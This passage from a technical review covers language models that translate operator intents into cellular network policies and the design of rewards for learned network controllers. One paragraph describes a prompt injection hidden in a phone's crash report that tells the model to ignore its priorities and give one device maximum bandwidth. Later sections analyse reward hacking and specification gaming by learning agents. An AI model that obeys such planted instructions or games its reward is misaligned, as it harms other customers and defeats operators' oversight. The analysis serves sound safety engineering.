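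Some errors could affect other customers. Li and colleagues call a policy unsafe if it touches another customer's traffic or gives a customer critical priority without the right to it. With contradictory data for 57 cells, the four models they accessed through outside providers produced no unsafe policies, but the three smaller models they ran themselves did in 0.3 to 1 percent of cases. A permission check could catch many of these policies because it depends only on who owns the traffic. It wouldn't catch a policy that prioritizes a customer's own video in the wrong place.

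Operators' real requests may produce more errors than the requests in this benchmark. Li and colleagues kept a request only if another language model, which had not seen the answer, recovered the intended policy in full. This makes the scoring fair, but it removes the vague requests that people are likely to write.

### Asking the operator to confirm

The language model in Hashemi Natanzi and colleagues' system sometimes misread the vague intent "protect cell-edge users", which could refer to congestion, interference or failed handovers. They report that templates with clarifying questions made the model significantly more reliable, but they don't give a rate.

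ORION is also designed to ask the operator for a correction when a request lacks a required field or contains an impossible value. The error message goes back to the language model, which then questions the operator. Machado and colleagues haven't yet evaluated these dialogues. The design would miss the journalists' mistake, because their request is complete and triggers no error.

IntAgent is meant to request human approval before any action that could change the network's state. In the published pseudocode, however, the agent runs a tool before checking the result for a safety violation, so approval could come after the change unless the tool itself holds the change back.

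In *AI-driven Intent-Based Networking Approach for Self-configuration of Next Generation Networks*, Hossain and Aljoby (2026) propose software that prompts the model again if a policy fails the schema check, and involves the operator only when it can't resolve a conflict with an existing policy. This saves the operator's time, but a well-formed policy with the wrong goal may not conflict with anything, and then nobody reviews it.

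The way an interpretation is presented can also affect whether the operator notices a mistake. A journalist's producer might approve a form showing "120 Mbps" in a technically named field, but would probably object to the sentence "this reserves capacity for downloading video to the cameras". None of these studies measures how often operators notice a wrong interpretation when asked to confirm it.

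### The objection that language models are unpredictable

Gajjar and Shah (2026) argue in *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* that a language model should interpret the operator's goals and direct the network's learned controllers, even rewriting their reward functions, while the controllers keep making the fast decisions. A learned controller that shares out spectrum can't read a service contract, an equipment manual or an error log, so people have to convert their contents into thresholds and rewards. Separate controllers can also work against each other.

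The main objection to translating intents with a language model is that it can give different answers to the same request, or a confident but false answer, in a network that carries emergency calls. When Hashemi Natanzi and colleagues had a language model classify congestion directly, it gave inconsistent outputs for identical inputs and sometimes reported congestion that didn't exist.

Gajjar and Shah accept the objection but argue that the network should treat a model's output as a proposal. Software would check each proposal against logical rules and 3GPP standards, then test it in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network, before anything changed on the live one. Restricting what the model can write also helps. When Hashemi Natanzi and colleagues repeated their template test with three other language models, all four models produced identical xApps. This was a single demonstration,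 so it can't show how the models would handle vaguer requests.

Rules can reject an impossible setting, and a simulation can show that a change would slow the network down. But neither can detect that the model misread which users the operator meant, unless someone has recorded the intended group separately from the model's interpretation. Hossain and Aljoby leave open which properties software can guarantee before deployment and which require evidence from the running network.

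Letting a model read logs also creates a security risk that a purely numerical controller doesn't have. Gajjar and Shah describe an attacker who hides an instruction in a phone's crash report, telling the model to ignore its priorities and give one device the maximum bandwidth. If the model followed the instruction, the resulting policy could still pass checks that its format is right, its operations are permitted and its numbers are in range.

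## Turning an intent into a reward function

An intent can contain several targets in different units, but a reinforcement learning agent needs a single number to score each action. A developer therefore has to decide how to combine kilowatt-hours, milliseconds and the number of badly served users. Most intents don't specify this, so two developers can understand an intent correctly and still train controllers that behave differently.

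### Weighted sums

A common method, according to Lu and colleagues, is to multiply each KPI by a weight and add the results:

r = w₁k₁ + w₂k₂ + … + wₙkₙ

Suppose the intent is "save energy but protect users". At one site, putting a cell to sleep saves 30 percent of the energy and leaves 4 percent of users below their throughput target. Leaving the cell on does neither. A developer might write

r = w × saving − (1 − w) × share of users below target

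Staying on scores 0, and sleeping scores 0.30w − 0.04(1 − w), or 0.34w − 0.04. The agent therefore learns to put the cell to sleep when w is above 0.04/0.34, about 0.12, and to leave it on when w is below that, but the intent does not determine w.

Equal weights (w = 0.5) favor sleeping, which scores +0.13, because the formula then treats one percentage point of energy as equal to one percentage point of users. The cell stays on only if a point of users has more than 7.5 times the weight of a point of energy. The preference weights in a 3GPP intent don't solve this problem. If the operator gave energy a 4 and service a 6, the developer might set w to 0.4. Sleeping would then score +0.096, so the cell would sleep even though the operator gave service the higher weight.

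The result also depends on what the percentages refer to. If the site is one of ten equal sites in a district, the same saving is 3 percent of the district's energy. A developer who used that figure but still counted users at the site would move the flip point to 0.04/0.07, about 0.57. At w = 0.5 the cell would then stay on.

A weighted sum can also rule out a compromise completely. Suppose the site could reduce the cell's power instead, which saves 12 percent of the energy and leaves 2 percent of users below target:

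| Action | Energy saved | Users below target | Reward at w = 0.05 | Reward at w = 0.13 | Reward at w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reduce power | 12% | 2% | −0.013 | −0.002 | +0.036 |
| Sleep | 30% | 4% | −0.023 | +0.004 | +0.096 |

No value of w makes reduced power the best action. An operator who accepts at most 3 percent of users below target at any moment would choose reduced power, but the developer would have to express that requirement as a hard limit instead of a weight.

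Published rewards usually have more terms. *Hierarchical Multi-Timescale Deep Reinforcement Learning for QoS-Aware AI-RAN Configuration* (2026) scores each data flow by the share of its traffic that the network serves, minus penalties for exceeding its delay and reliability limits. The weights vary by traffic type and follow the relative service requirements in a 3GPP standard, which gives them a documented basis. However, the standard's delay and loss limits don't determine how heavily to penalize a late packet relative to lost traffic.

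The reward is then averaged over the active flows in each cell, and again over the cells with at least one active flow. If one cell has a single flow scoring −1 and another has 99 flows scoring +1, the network scores 0. An average over all 100 flows would be 0.98. The two-step average protects users in quiet cells, but it also gives each user in a crowded cell less influence on the score.

*Cross-Layer Optimization and System-Level Design of Next-Generation Wireless Networks* describes tests of 23 xApps in which the choice of slice weights significantly changed performance and sometimes made control inefficient. By contrast, in *Feasibility-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for O-CU and O-DU Mapping in 6G O-RAN* (2026), a reward bonus for using servers efficiently did not consistently improve efficiency.

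### Thresholds and sigmoids for each slice

A plain weighted sum keeps rewarding throughput after a customer has enough. Many slices instead have a target, and missing it matters much more than exceeding it. Lotfi, Rajoli and Afghah (2025), in *Prompt-Tuned LLM-Augmented DRL for Dynamic O-RAN Network Slicing*, use a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, for each slice:

slice reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(Q − T)/T))

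Q is the measured service quality, T is the target, and α sets how steeply the curve rises around the target. With a target of 100 Mbps and α = 10, the reward for a slice is 0.27 at 90 Mbps, 0.50 at 100 and 0.73 at 110. Going from 150 to 200 Mbps adds less than 0.01, so the agent gains little by taking spectrum from a slice that needs it.

If a slice falls below its target by more than a set margin, the agent also receives a penalty:

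penalty = exp(δ(T − Q)/T)

With a 100 Mbps target, a 20 percent margin and δ = 2, the penalty is zero at 81 Mbps, about 1.5 at 79 and 1.8 at 70. An SLA might supply the target, but the developer still has to choose α, δ and the margin.

Lotfi, Rajoli and Afghah (2025), in *ORAN-GUIDE*, use a more elaborate version for three slices: high throughput, many simple devices, and low delay. It first calculates a score for each slice:

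- 1 + β(Q − T)/T if the slice meets its target
- exp(−κ(T − Q)/T) if it doesn't

β and κ are constants. The score then goes through a sigmoid, and the reward is the sum over the slices minus a penalty for severe failures like the one above. Lower delay is better, so the delay figure has to be inverted first. Otherwise the formula would reward the agent for making users wait.

Because the first score is never negative, its sigmoid always lies between 0.5 and 1. A severe failure lowers the reward by more than 1, which is more than the other two slices could together gain from their sigmoid terms. This strongly discourages the agent from sacrificing one slice to improve two that already perform acceptably.

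However, the reward leaves out the priority weights that *ORAN-GUIDE* gives each slice in its initial optimisation problem so that critical services come first. If there is too little spectrum for both video and a low-delay service, the same percentage shortfall in either one reduces the reward equally. An operator's decision to put a hospital first would not affect the agent's reward unless the developer changed the formula or the hospital's target.

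The service measure for simple devices multiplies the share of devices above a minimum data rate by the slice's total throughput. Serving every device with a combined 100 Mbps therefore scores the same as serving half of them with a combined 200 Mbps, even though the slice is meant to connect many devices.

*ORAN-GUIDE* uses one language model to describe the state of the network in words and another to convert the description into numbers for the agent. Neither model writes the reward. In simulations with 50 to 200 users, this method raised the service measures for the three slices by 88, 62 and 66 percent compared with ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning. The experiment tested ways of describing the network to the agent, so it doesn't show whether the reward it used is better than another.

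*Objective-Aware Policy Orchestration for O-RAN Service Provisioning* (2026) separates compliance from other goals more sharply. Outcomes that meet the constraints score from 0 to 1 and violations score from −1 to −0.1, so a violation always scores lower than a compliant outcome, however much energy it saves. Within those ranges, the weights for energy, delay and other KPIs depend on the operator's chosen objective.

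This ordering applies to outcomes, but an agent that maximises its average score could still take risks. It would choose an action that scores 0.9 nine times out of ten and −0.1 the other time, for an average of 0.8, over a safe action that always scores 0.7.

### A reward that depends on the intent

In *The LLM as a Network Operator*, Giwa, Adewole and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model read each intent and choose the reward's weights. This vision paper presents definitions and mathematical arguments but no trained system, and the weights it gives are illustrative.

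The state of the network has a utility U, a weighted sum of throughput, latency and energy consumption. The reward for an action is the change in utility:

R = U(next state) − U(current state)

Without discounting, the rewards over a night add up to

(U₁ − U₀) + (U₂ − U₁) + … + (U_T − U_{T−1}) = U_T − U₀

When the reward is the change in utility at each step, the total reward depends only on the first and last states. Suppose utility is 80 at 01:00, drops to 20 for most of the night and returns to 80 by 05:00. The agent receives −60 for the drop and +60 for the recovery, so despite the hours of poor service its total is 0, the same as if utility had stayed at 80.

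Discounting changes this. With a discount factor γ below 1 and no fixed end, the total becomes

−U₀ + (1 − γ)(U₁ + γU₂ + γ²U₃ + …)

Every state now affects the discounted return. At γ = 0.9, a drop of 60 that starts immediately and lasts 30 steps reduces that return by about 57. Using the same reward for fixed four-hour episodes without discounting would reintroduce the problem.

Giwa and colleagues also prove that utility never falls if the system always picks the action that gives the highest utility at the next step. They assume that doing nothing leaves the network unchanged. In a real network, users arrive and radio conditions change whatever the controller does, so utility can still fall.

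A more serious gap is that the example weights account for neither service quality nor time of day. For the intent "Reduce energy consumption during off-peak hours", the weights for throughput, latency and energy are [0, 0, −1]. Utility is then minus the energy used, so switching everything off scores best. Another component would have to apply these weights only during off-peak hours.

The proposal includes a validator that checks commands against limits and safety rules. It could block a complete shutdown if someone had written a rule against it, but the controller would still earn more reward by shutting down as much as the rules allowed. *Agentic AI for Intent Management and Control in Autonomous Communication Networks* (Demirel, Wang and Soldati, 2026) states the missing condition that energy goals must not disrupt service.

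For a hospital's low-latency intent, latency correctly has a large negative weight, but the energy weight has a plus sign. If that weight is positive, the reward increases as the network uses more energy.

### Language models as reward designers

*Large Language Model (LLM)-enabled Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Network Optimization* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways for a language model to supply a reward. The model can score outcomes itself or write code that calculates the score. Engineers can read and test the code before training, whereas a model's own scores are harder to inspect.

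Zheng and colleagues report that, in a network for low-flying aircraft such as drones, agents trained with rewards designed by a language model used up to 6.2 percent less energy than agents with hand-written rewards. That figure is for 2-megabit packets. The result doesn't show how much energy a cellular operator would save, or whether the generated reward would protect users whom the operator forgot to mention.

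*LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) presents LARGE, a system that revises its rewards based on results. One language-model agent designs a reward, and another turns it into code and checks that the simulator provides every variable the code needs. A third agent summarises the network's performance to guide the next revision. The revisions aim for a target goodput, the rate at which useful data arrives. A person must still choose that target, and the network could reach it while serving some users badly.

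Basic software tests can't find that kind of mistake. The system in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) generates several candidate rewards in Python and checks that each one runs and returns the right type of output. A candidate for the sleeping cell that added the share of badly served users instead of subtracting it would pass both checks.

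People can also write the formula and let a language model choose only its weights. In *Optimization-as-a-Service via Multi-Agent Large Language Model for Radio Access Networks* (2026), an agent sets five weights according to the state of the network. It learns from pairs of weight settings in which one is marked as better. For the sleeping cell, an operator could compare the results of two values of w instead of naming a number. The comparisons would still need to cover unusual cases, such as the only cell serving a road.

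In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), people define the score and a language model writes the control program. The score rewards meeting SLAs and serving ordinary traffic, and penalises frequent changes to the allocation. Meeting a slice's threshold rather than missing it raises the score by 1.5 times that slice's weight. The model revises the best programs using their scores and a summary of how they ran. As with ALLSTaR's schedulers, engineers can inspect the resulting program.

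### Controllers that accept a new target

To let a learned controller respond to a new target without retraining, a developer can include the target in the state and vary it during training.

*DRL-based Latency-Aware Network Slicing in O-RAN with Time-Varying SLAs* (Raftopoulos, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) presents an xApp that chooses how many PRBs to give a slice. Its inputs are the delay limit, the share of packets that must meet it, and recent network measurements. The reward has one term for meeting the SLA and another for using fewer PRBs.

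For each training episode, the researchers chose a delay limit at random between 10 and 110 ms. The trained agent met the SLA at both limits they tested, 30 and 110 ms, without retraining. An agent trained with the neural-network version of Q-learning also met both limits but always used 30 PRBs. The first agent used 30 percent fewer PRBs at 30 ms and 60 percent fewer at 110 ms.

The evidence for other targets is limited. The required share of packets was also an input, but it stayed at 90 percent throughout this experiment, so the results don't show that the agent can adapt to a different share. The data came from an emulator in which every user had constant traffic of 1.5 Mbps.

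The published reward formula also appears to contain a reversed inequality. As printed, it gives the agent the bonus for saving PRBs only when the share of packets delivered within the delay limit is at or below the required share. If the requirement is 90 percent and the steepness of the SLA term is 10, the agent would earn about 0.73 for delivering every packet on time, but about 1 for giving the slice no PRBs and delivering nothing on time. The agent's results suggest that this is a misprint, but a developer who copied the formula would train an agent to withhold PRBs from the slice.

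Another approach is to train one controller for many weights and choose the weights while it runs. *From Intents to Actions* (Demirel, Soldati and Wang, 2026) applies this to link adaptation, which determines how much data to pack into each transmission. Denser packing carries more data but fails more often when the signal is weak. The reward has separate parts for the data each packet delivers and the radio resources it uses. The controller takes the weight ω on delivered data as an input.

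When the weight ω is near 0, almost every transmission succeeds but throughput is low. Throughput peaks when ω is about 0.34. When ω is near 1, which gives delivered data the most weight, about 60 percent of data blocks fail. An operator who set ω to 1 to maximize throughput would therefore get a poor result.

A separate optimiser therefore searches for the weight. The intent sets its objective and limits, such as the highest throughput with 99.99 percent reliability for critical traffic. About once a second, the optimiser compares the results with those limits, updates a statistical model of how the weights affect performance, and tries a new setting. In a two-minute simulation, critical traffic exceeded 99.99 percent reliability for 94 percent of the run, although the intent specified that level as a guarantee.

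The later paper by Demirel and colleagues compares this system with fixed-reward agents across 100 simulated runs. For critical traffic, the median share of failed blocks was 0.39 percent, compared with 6.29 percent for an agent whose reward was set for reliability. Median streaming speed was 23.2 Mbps, about the same as the 23.0 Mbps for another agent trained for throughput. The system used one trained controller for both services, while the fixed-reward method needed two.

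A language model translates the intent into the objective and limits for the search. In a test of 1,000 artificial intents, every translation had a valid format, but only 92 percent had the right meaning. In the remaining cases, the optimiser would look for the best weights for the wrong goal.

The language model can also relax a target that the network can't meet, if the intent allows it. In one simulation, the operator asked for at least 7 Mbps for streaming users "when possible". After repeated failures, the model lowered the minimum to 4.25 Mbps, and total cell throughput rose by 7 percent. In the earlier paper, Demirel and colleagues explain that relaxing targets for users with poor reception frees resources for users with better reception. A user receiving 5 Mbps would meet the revised target but not the original. The system marks the target as revised, so an operator who checks that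 record can tell which target the user met.

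## Where reward functions have produced the wrong behaviour

Few papers on cellular networks report that an agent gamed its reward. Several describe a reward that led to unwanted behaviour, or would have without a correction, but the evidence varies. In some cases, researchers observed the behaviour in an agent they had trained. Other failures can be deduced from the reward formula, but no published run shows them. In other cases, designers anticipated a problem and added a penalty before training, so it is unknown what the agent would have done without it.

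### Link adaptation and retransmissions

The clearest observed case comes from link adaptation, where the agent chooses how densely to pack data. If a phone can't decode a packet, the base station resends it up to four times, and the phone can use the earlier copies to help decode the new one. An agent can exploit this by sending more data than the link can carry in one transmission and relying on the repeats.

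Demirel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Radio Access Networks*, designed a reward to discourage this. Attempt number n earns one of two amounts:

- SEₙ if the packet gets through
- −α × n if it doesn't

SEₙ is the spectral efficiency, the data delivered per unit of spectrum and transmission time, counting all n attempts. The constant α sets the penalty for a failure.

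Suppose a cautious setting delivers 2.8 units of data at the first attempt, while an aggressive setting sends 6 units, fails once and succeeds on the second attempt, for an efficiency of 6/2 = 3. The aggressive setting earns the higher reward when α = 0, but setting α to 0.5 subtracts 0.5 for the failure and lowers its total to 2.5 (ignoring discounting), below the cautious setting's 2.8. Even at α = 0, the formula accounts for the spectrum that repeat attempts use, but not for the user's wait between attempts, which lowers throughput.

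Demirel and colleagues trained one agent with each of three values of α and compared them in simulation:

| α | Blocks that failed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Double-digit percentages | Highest spectral efficiency, reduced throughput |
| 0.5 | In between | Highest throughput in most tests |
| 2 | Low single-digit percentages | Too little data per transmission, reduced throughput |

With one user in one cell, the agent trained at α = 0 had lower throughput than the conventional method, while the agent trained at α = 0.5 did slightly better than it. The conventional method aims for a fixed share of failed blocks, typically 10 percent, but the learned agent has no such target. Its reward discourages failures by counting the spectrum that repeats use and by applying a penalty, set by α, to each failed attempt. The results at α = 0 show that counting the spectrum isn't enough by itself. Too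 large a penalty also reduces performance. For fast-moving users, the gain in spectral efficiency over the conventional method fell from about 40 percent at α = 0 to about 15 percent at α = 2.

### Slices that lose out in a weighted sum

*PandORA* (2024) compares 23 xApps that divide a base station's capacity among three slices for broadband, simple devices and low-delay traffic. It extends *A Comparative Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based xApps in O-RAN* (Tsampazi, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023), which compared 12 xApps. The researchers trained the agents on recorded data, then tested them on a radio emulator with six users and 50 physical resource blocks (PRBs).

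The reward is a weighted sum of broadband throughput, packets sent to simple devices, and data waiting in the low-delay slice's buffer, which counts against the agent. The default weights are about 72 per Mbps, 0.23 per packet and −0.00005 per byte. The different units make these weights hard to compare, but at the highest values in the researchers' historical data, broadband contributes 1,000 points, simple devices about 70 and the buffer about −1.

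The agent with the best broadband result sent the fewest packets to simple devices. It controlled both the division of PRBs among slices and the scheduling method within each slice, and it had a discount factor of 0.5. The agent that sent the most packets controlled only the division of PRBs and had a discount factor of 0.99. Applying the weights to their median results gives approximate scores:

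| Agent | Broadband | Packets to simple devices | Score, default weights | Score, packet weight 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRBs and scheduling | 4.168 Mbps | 16 | 304 | 324 |
| PRBs only | 3.636 Mbps | 37 | 270 | 317 |

Tsampazi and colleagues also trained agents with the packet weight raised from 0.23 to 1.5. The agent that controlled both PRBs and scheduling then sent 21 packets, an increase of 31 percent, and its broadband throughput rose by 1 percent. However, 21 packets is still far below 37. Even at the higher weight, the result with 16 packets scores higher than the one with 37, as the last column shows. The result with 37 would score higher only if the packet weight were above about 1.8.

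The researchers observed this pattern in tests after training and describe it as competition between slices. The weights put most of the value on broadband and the agents delivered it, so this isn't clearly specification gaming. It would be a failure if the operator expected a minimum service for simple devices, because the reward doesn't include one.

The outcome also depends on how often the agent receives reports and acts, and on which actions it is permitted. An agent that controlled only scheduling reached just 2.1 Mbps of broadband throughput under the default weights. With the same reward, throughput rose to 4.0 Mbps when the base station sent its reports every 100 milliseconds instead of every second and the agent's actions also took effect more often. The permitted actions limit how badly a slice can do. *PandORA* lists 16 ways to divide the 50 PRBs, and all of them give simple devices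 at least 3.

The base station can't measure end-to-end delay, so the reward uses the low-delay slice's buffer as a substitute. The median buffer was empty in almost every test, which suggests the slice did well, but a median can be zero even when data is waiting in nearly half of the readings.

### Requests that shrink towards zero

Tehrani and Alsoliman (2025), in *Percentile-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning and Reward Based Personalization*, describe an agent that decides every second how many PRBs to request for a slice. In their main test, 90 percent of packets must arrive within 5 ms, and the agent should meet that target with as few PRBs as possible. Optimisation theory suggests the reward

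r = −N + λ(p − 0.9)

where N is the number of PRBs, p is the share of packets that arrive on time, and λ sets the value of punctuality.

Until the slice has enough PRBs for any packets to arrive on time, p stays at zero and each extra PRB lowers the score by one point. Suppose λ is 100 and every packet is late at 30 PRBs. The agent scores −120 at 30 PRBs, −110 at 20 and −90 at zero. Each cut raises the score, so an agent that starts in this range learns to request fewer and fewer PRBs.

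Tehrani and Alsoliman derive this failure from the formula and a delay curve, and do not report a run that ended at zero. With λ = 100, the best choice in their example is 55 PRBs, which just meets the target and scores −55. An agent that settles on zero PRBs has failed to find the highest reward, so this is a training failure rather than specification gaming. If λ were below about 61, however, requesting no PRBs would score higher than meeting the target, and a perfectly trained agent would leave the slice without any.

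The repaired reward function uses separate formulas for results below and above the target. Below the target, adding PRBs raises the reward even while every packet is still late. The highest reward is still at 55 PRBs, but the agent can find it more easily. In simulation, the repaired agent used 56 PRBs on average and delivered 89 percent of packets on time, one percentage point short of the target.

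The formula for results above the target appears to contain a sign error. As printed, the reward increases as more PRBs are allocated, even after every packet is on time. The reported scores suggest that the code lowers the reward instead, because a fixed allocation of 120 PRBs delivered every packet on time but had the worst average reward in the comparison.

The same simulation showed a failure caused by averaging. Tehrani and Alsoliman trained another agent with a reward that peaks when the mean delay is 5 ms. It achieved a mean of 4.86 ms with 55 PRBs, but only 75 percent of packets arrived within 5 ms. An operator who checked only the mean would have missed the late packets. Rewarding the share of packets that arrived within 5 ms instead raised that share by 14 percentage points and used about one more PRB.

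The stated constraint applies to every user, but the agent's reward may use a percentage calculated across all the slice's packets. If so, a user who accounts for no more than 10 percent of those packets could receive every one late without the slice missing its target.

### Allocations that disconnect sessions

*Near-Real-Time Resource Slicing for QoS Optimization in 5G O-RAN* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a failure on a testbed with ten smartphones. Its xApp, xSlice, keeps learning while the network runs. The xApp's reward is a bonus for leaving PRBs unused minus "regret", which measures how far sessions fall short of their throughput, delay and reliability targets.

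When sessions or radio conditions changed, regret fluctuated sharply and the agent made poor allocations that disconnected some sessions. Yan and colleagues give the example of a session that disconnects if it gets fewer than 5 PRBs, which causes a long delay and high regret.

Disconnection lowered the reward, so this was unstable learning rather than specification gaming. The formula could still have made the problem worse, because the incentive to save PRBs is strongest when a slice has few left, which is when a session is most likely to lose its connection. The bonus for a slice with n PRBs is 1/(n + C), where C is a constant the developers choose. With C = 1, cutting a slice from 50 PRBs to 45 adds only 0.002 to the reward, but cutting it from 5 to 0 adds 0.83.

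The repair replaces the reward for such an allocation with a fixed penalty equal to 20 percent of the highest achievable reward. xSlice stores the bad result in the agent's memory but doesn't immediately use it to update the policy. In a test with ten sessions, regret varied widely without the penalty and was lower with it. The test didn't compare the number of disconnections, so it doesn't show how many the penalty prevented.

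xSlice could learn from these failures because disconnected sessions still added to regret. A reward that dropped them from the calculation would turn disconnection into an advantage.

### Cells that sleep and users who disappear

In the earlier example of a sleeping cell, sleep saved 30 percent of the energy and left 4 percent of users below their throughput target, so it paid only when the energy weight w was above about 0.12. Suppose the KPI for harm counts only connected users, and those 4 percent lose their connection. None of the remaining users is below target, so the measured harm is zero and the reward for sleeping is

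r = w × 0.30 − (1 − w) × 0 = 0.30w

Keeping the cell on scores 0, so putting it to sleep scores higher at every positive weight. Increasing the weight on users can't fix this, because the weight is multiplied by zero. The reward would also favour disconnecting 4 percent of users over reducing the cell's power, which would keep everyone connected but slow service for 2 percent of users.

If some of the disconnected users already had slow service, putting the cell to sleep would even appear to improve service. Suppose 2 percent of users are below target while the cell is on, and all of them lose their connection when it sleeps. Staying on now scores −0.02(1 − w), while sleeping still scores 0.30w. Even at w = 0, where energy has no weight, sleeping scores 0 and staying on scores −0.02, so the agent would disconnect these users to raise the average service of those who remain connected.

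The developer can repair the formula by recording who is connected before the cell goes to sleep and counting anyone who then loses service as harmed. This restores the original reward and its threshold. The network still has to distinguish users who lost their signal from those who turned off their phones or left the area. The developer may also want to penalise a lost connection more heavily than slow service.

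This example is derived from the formula, not from a published agent. Designers of published energy-saving agents anticipated similar problems. *Energy Efficient Sleep Mode Optimization in 5G mmWave Networks* (2025) assigns an agent to each of several base stations and gives all the agents the same reward. The reward rises when some stations sleep while service stays good, and becomes negative when sleep makes service poor. A separate, strict penalty applies if every station is asleep and service fails. If the service measure counted only connected users, that penalty would never apply, because no users would be connected and the measure would record no failure.

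In *Design and Evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy Saving*, Bordin, Lacava and colleagues (2024) trained six agents for an xApp that switches seven cells on and off. The reward penalises energy use, frequent switching and leaving users with a very weak signal. The switching penalty falls the longer a cell stays active, from 0.9 after 100 milliseconds to about 0.35 after one second.

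The reward's energy term multiplies the number of data units a cell sends by its transmit power, so a cell that is on but idle appears to use no energy. A separate penalty for each active cell corrects for this. All six agents had every penalty, with different weights, so comparing them can't show what an agent would do without one. The simulation also included a 4G base station that the agent couldn't switch off. A policy trained there would need more testing before an operator used it where users have no such fallback.

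### Limits that apply over time

An operator may promise that a user loses no more than a certain share of packets on average over time. A reward that scores each moment separately can't tell whether the user has already suffered a long period of losses. Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines for Sleep Control in Mobile Networks*, identify this problem in the simple reward

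r = energy saving − excess packet loss − throughput shortfall

The formula has two other weaknesses. First, excess loss and throughput shortfall can be negative when the network does better than required, so good results for one group can offset bad results for another. If users with urgent data lose 15 percent of packets when the limit is 5 percent, the formula subtracts 0.10 from the reward. But if other users exceed their required throughput by 10 percent of the maximum, the formula adds 0.10, which cancels the penalty. Second, the formula averages within each group, although the limits apply to every user. If half of the users with urgent data lose no packets and the other half lose 10 percent, the average is 5 percent and the reward shows no violation.

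Levina and colleagues fix this by adding a "reward machine", a small memory that keeps a numbered level for each type of limit. The level rises when the network violates the limit and falls when it does better than required, but never below zero. A higher level means a larger penalty, and the agent can see the level when it chooses an action. Because packet loss and throughput have separate levels, a surplus in one can't cancel a violation in the other. The reward machine still averages across the users in each group.

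The number of levels matters because the reward machine rounds each violation to a whole number of steps. With a scale of 10, packet loss 4 percentage points above the limit gives 0.4 steps, which rounds to zero, so the network could exceed the limit by that amount indefinitely without changing the level. With a scale of 100, the same violation raises the level by 4 steps each time. Levina and colleagues note that more levels also make the task harder to learn.

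A short time window can also cause trouble in handover. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Approach for Adaptive Handover Protocols* (2025), an agent chooses which base station should serve a phone. Its reward favours a strong signal and adds a bonus for the strongest station. If the strongest signal alternates between two stations, following that part of the reward could send the phone back and forth between them, a problem called ping-pong. Changing the target during a handover also cancels the preparation and restarts it, so an agent that keeps changing targets could leave the phone with a station whose signal is failing. The reward therefore also includes penalties for ping-pong and failed radio links.

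### Sorting the failures by cause

The table groups the failures by their main cause. "Derived" means the failure follows from the formula, and "anticipated" means the designers guarded against it or warned of it beforehand.

| Cause | Failure | Evidence | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing KPI | Link adaptation relies on retransmissions | Observed in simulation | Penalise failed attempts |
| Missing KPI | Simple devices get little service because the reward sets no minimum | Observed in an emulator | Raise their weight, or add a minimum |
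| Averaging | Mean delay meets the target while 25 percent of packets are late | Observed in simulation | Reward the share of packets on time |
| Averaging | Good service for some users hides violations for others | Derived | Score each user or limit separately |
| Wrong population | Disconnected users no longer count | Derived | Fix the list of users before acting |
| Short time window | Sleep control ignores earlier violations | Derived | Give the agent a memory of violations |
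| Short time window | Phones switch back and forth between stations | Anticipated | Penalise ping-pong |
| Simulator error | Agents learn from impossible networks | Anticipated | Keep simulated conditions realistic |

The last row comes from work on link adaptation by Demirel and colleagues, who train the agent in many randomly generated networks to prepare it for varied conditions. Without limits, this method can produce impossible networks, such as one where signals don't weaken with distance, and the agent may learn the wrong behaviour from them. They recommend that experts restrict the random values to plausible ranges.

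The right fix depends on what caused the wrong behaviour. Dharna and colleagues explain that a flawed reward generally requires a new reward, while a flawed training environment usually requires bug fixes or explicit constraints. For example, adding a coverage penalty won't help if users never lose coverage in the simulator.

The table omits the shrinking PRB requests and xSlice's disconnections because both were mainly learning problems. With a large enough λ, the slicing formula already scored the right allocation highest, and xSlice's reward already fell when a session disconnected. The repairs mainly gave the agents a clearer or steadier signal to learn from.

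An attack can also mislead an agent whose reward formula is sound. In *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* (Tashman and Cherkaoui, 2026), a jammer blocks selected transmissions, which lowers the rewards the agent learns from.

### Why reports are rare

Papers on cellular networks seldom use the terms "specification gaming" or "reward hacking" to describe their own results. Part of the reason may be that failed rewards go unpublished. A developer whose agent requests no PRBs will probably correct the formula and publish the version that works. The penalties in a published reward may have been added to fix earlier failures, but papers often don't explain whether the researchers observed the penalised behaviour or only anticipated it.

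Another reason is that many studies report only the KPIs they reward. If Tehrani and Alsoliman had reported only mean delay, the agent trained on it would have looked successful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style guide, recommends recording the real measures of success separately from the training reward. One of its hypothetical examples is a network controller that increases throughput by breaking delay limits. It also cites a formal 2022 definition under which a reward is "hackable" if optimising it can make the true result worse. Most practical rewards meet this definition to some degree, so the small number of reports is weak evidence that the problem is rare.

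Specification gaming may also be less common in these experiments than it would be in more capable systems. *PandORA*'s agents chose among at most 43 actions, and most of them used neural networks with three layers of 30 units, which limits how elaborate their strategies can be. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested flawed rewards in four other settings, including road traffic control. In a simulation of cars merging onto a motorway, agents with smaller neural networks let a car merge, while those with larger networks stopped it because this earned more reward. A reward that seems safe with a small network may therefore need retesting when a developer switches to a larger one.

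## Constraints and shields on learned controllers

In a weighted reward, a large energy saving can make up for bad service. An operator who has promised customers a minimum level of service needs a limit that no saving can offset. A developer can build the limit into training, so that the agent learns to stay within it, or put a check between the agent and the network. This check, called a shield, blocks or replaces actions that would break a rule.

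### Limits built into training

A constrained decision process gives the agent a reward r and a separate cost c at every step. Training looks for the policy that solves

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is the expected reward over time, J_c is the expected cost over time, and d is the cap. For the sleeping cell, r can be the share of energy saved and c the share of users below their throughput target. Suppose the operator caps c at 1 percent on average.

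A common training method turns the cap into a price. The agent maximises r − λc, where λ is a number called a Lagrange multiplier. After each batch of experience, the training software adjusts it:

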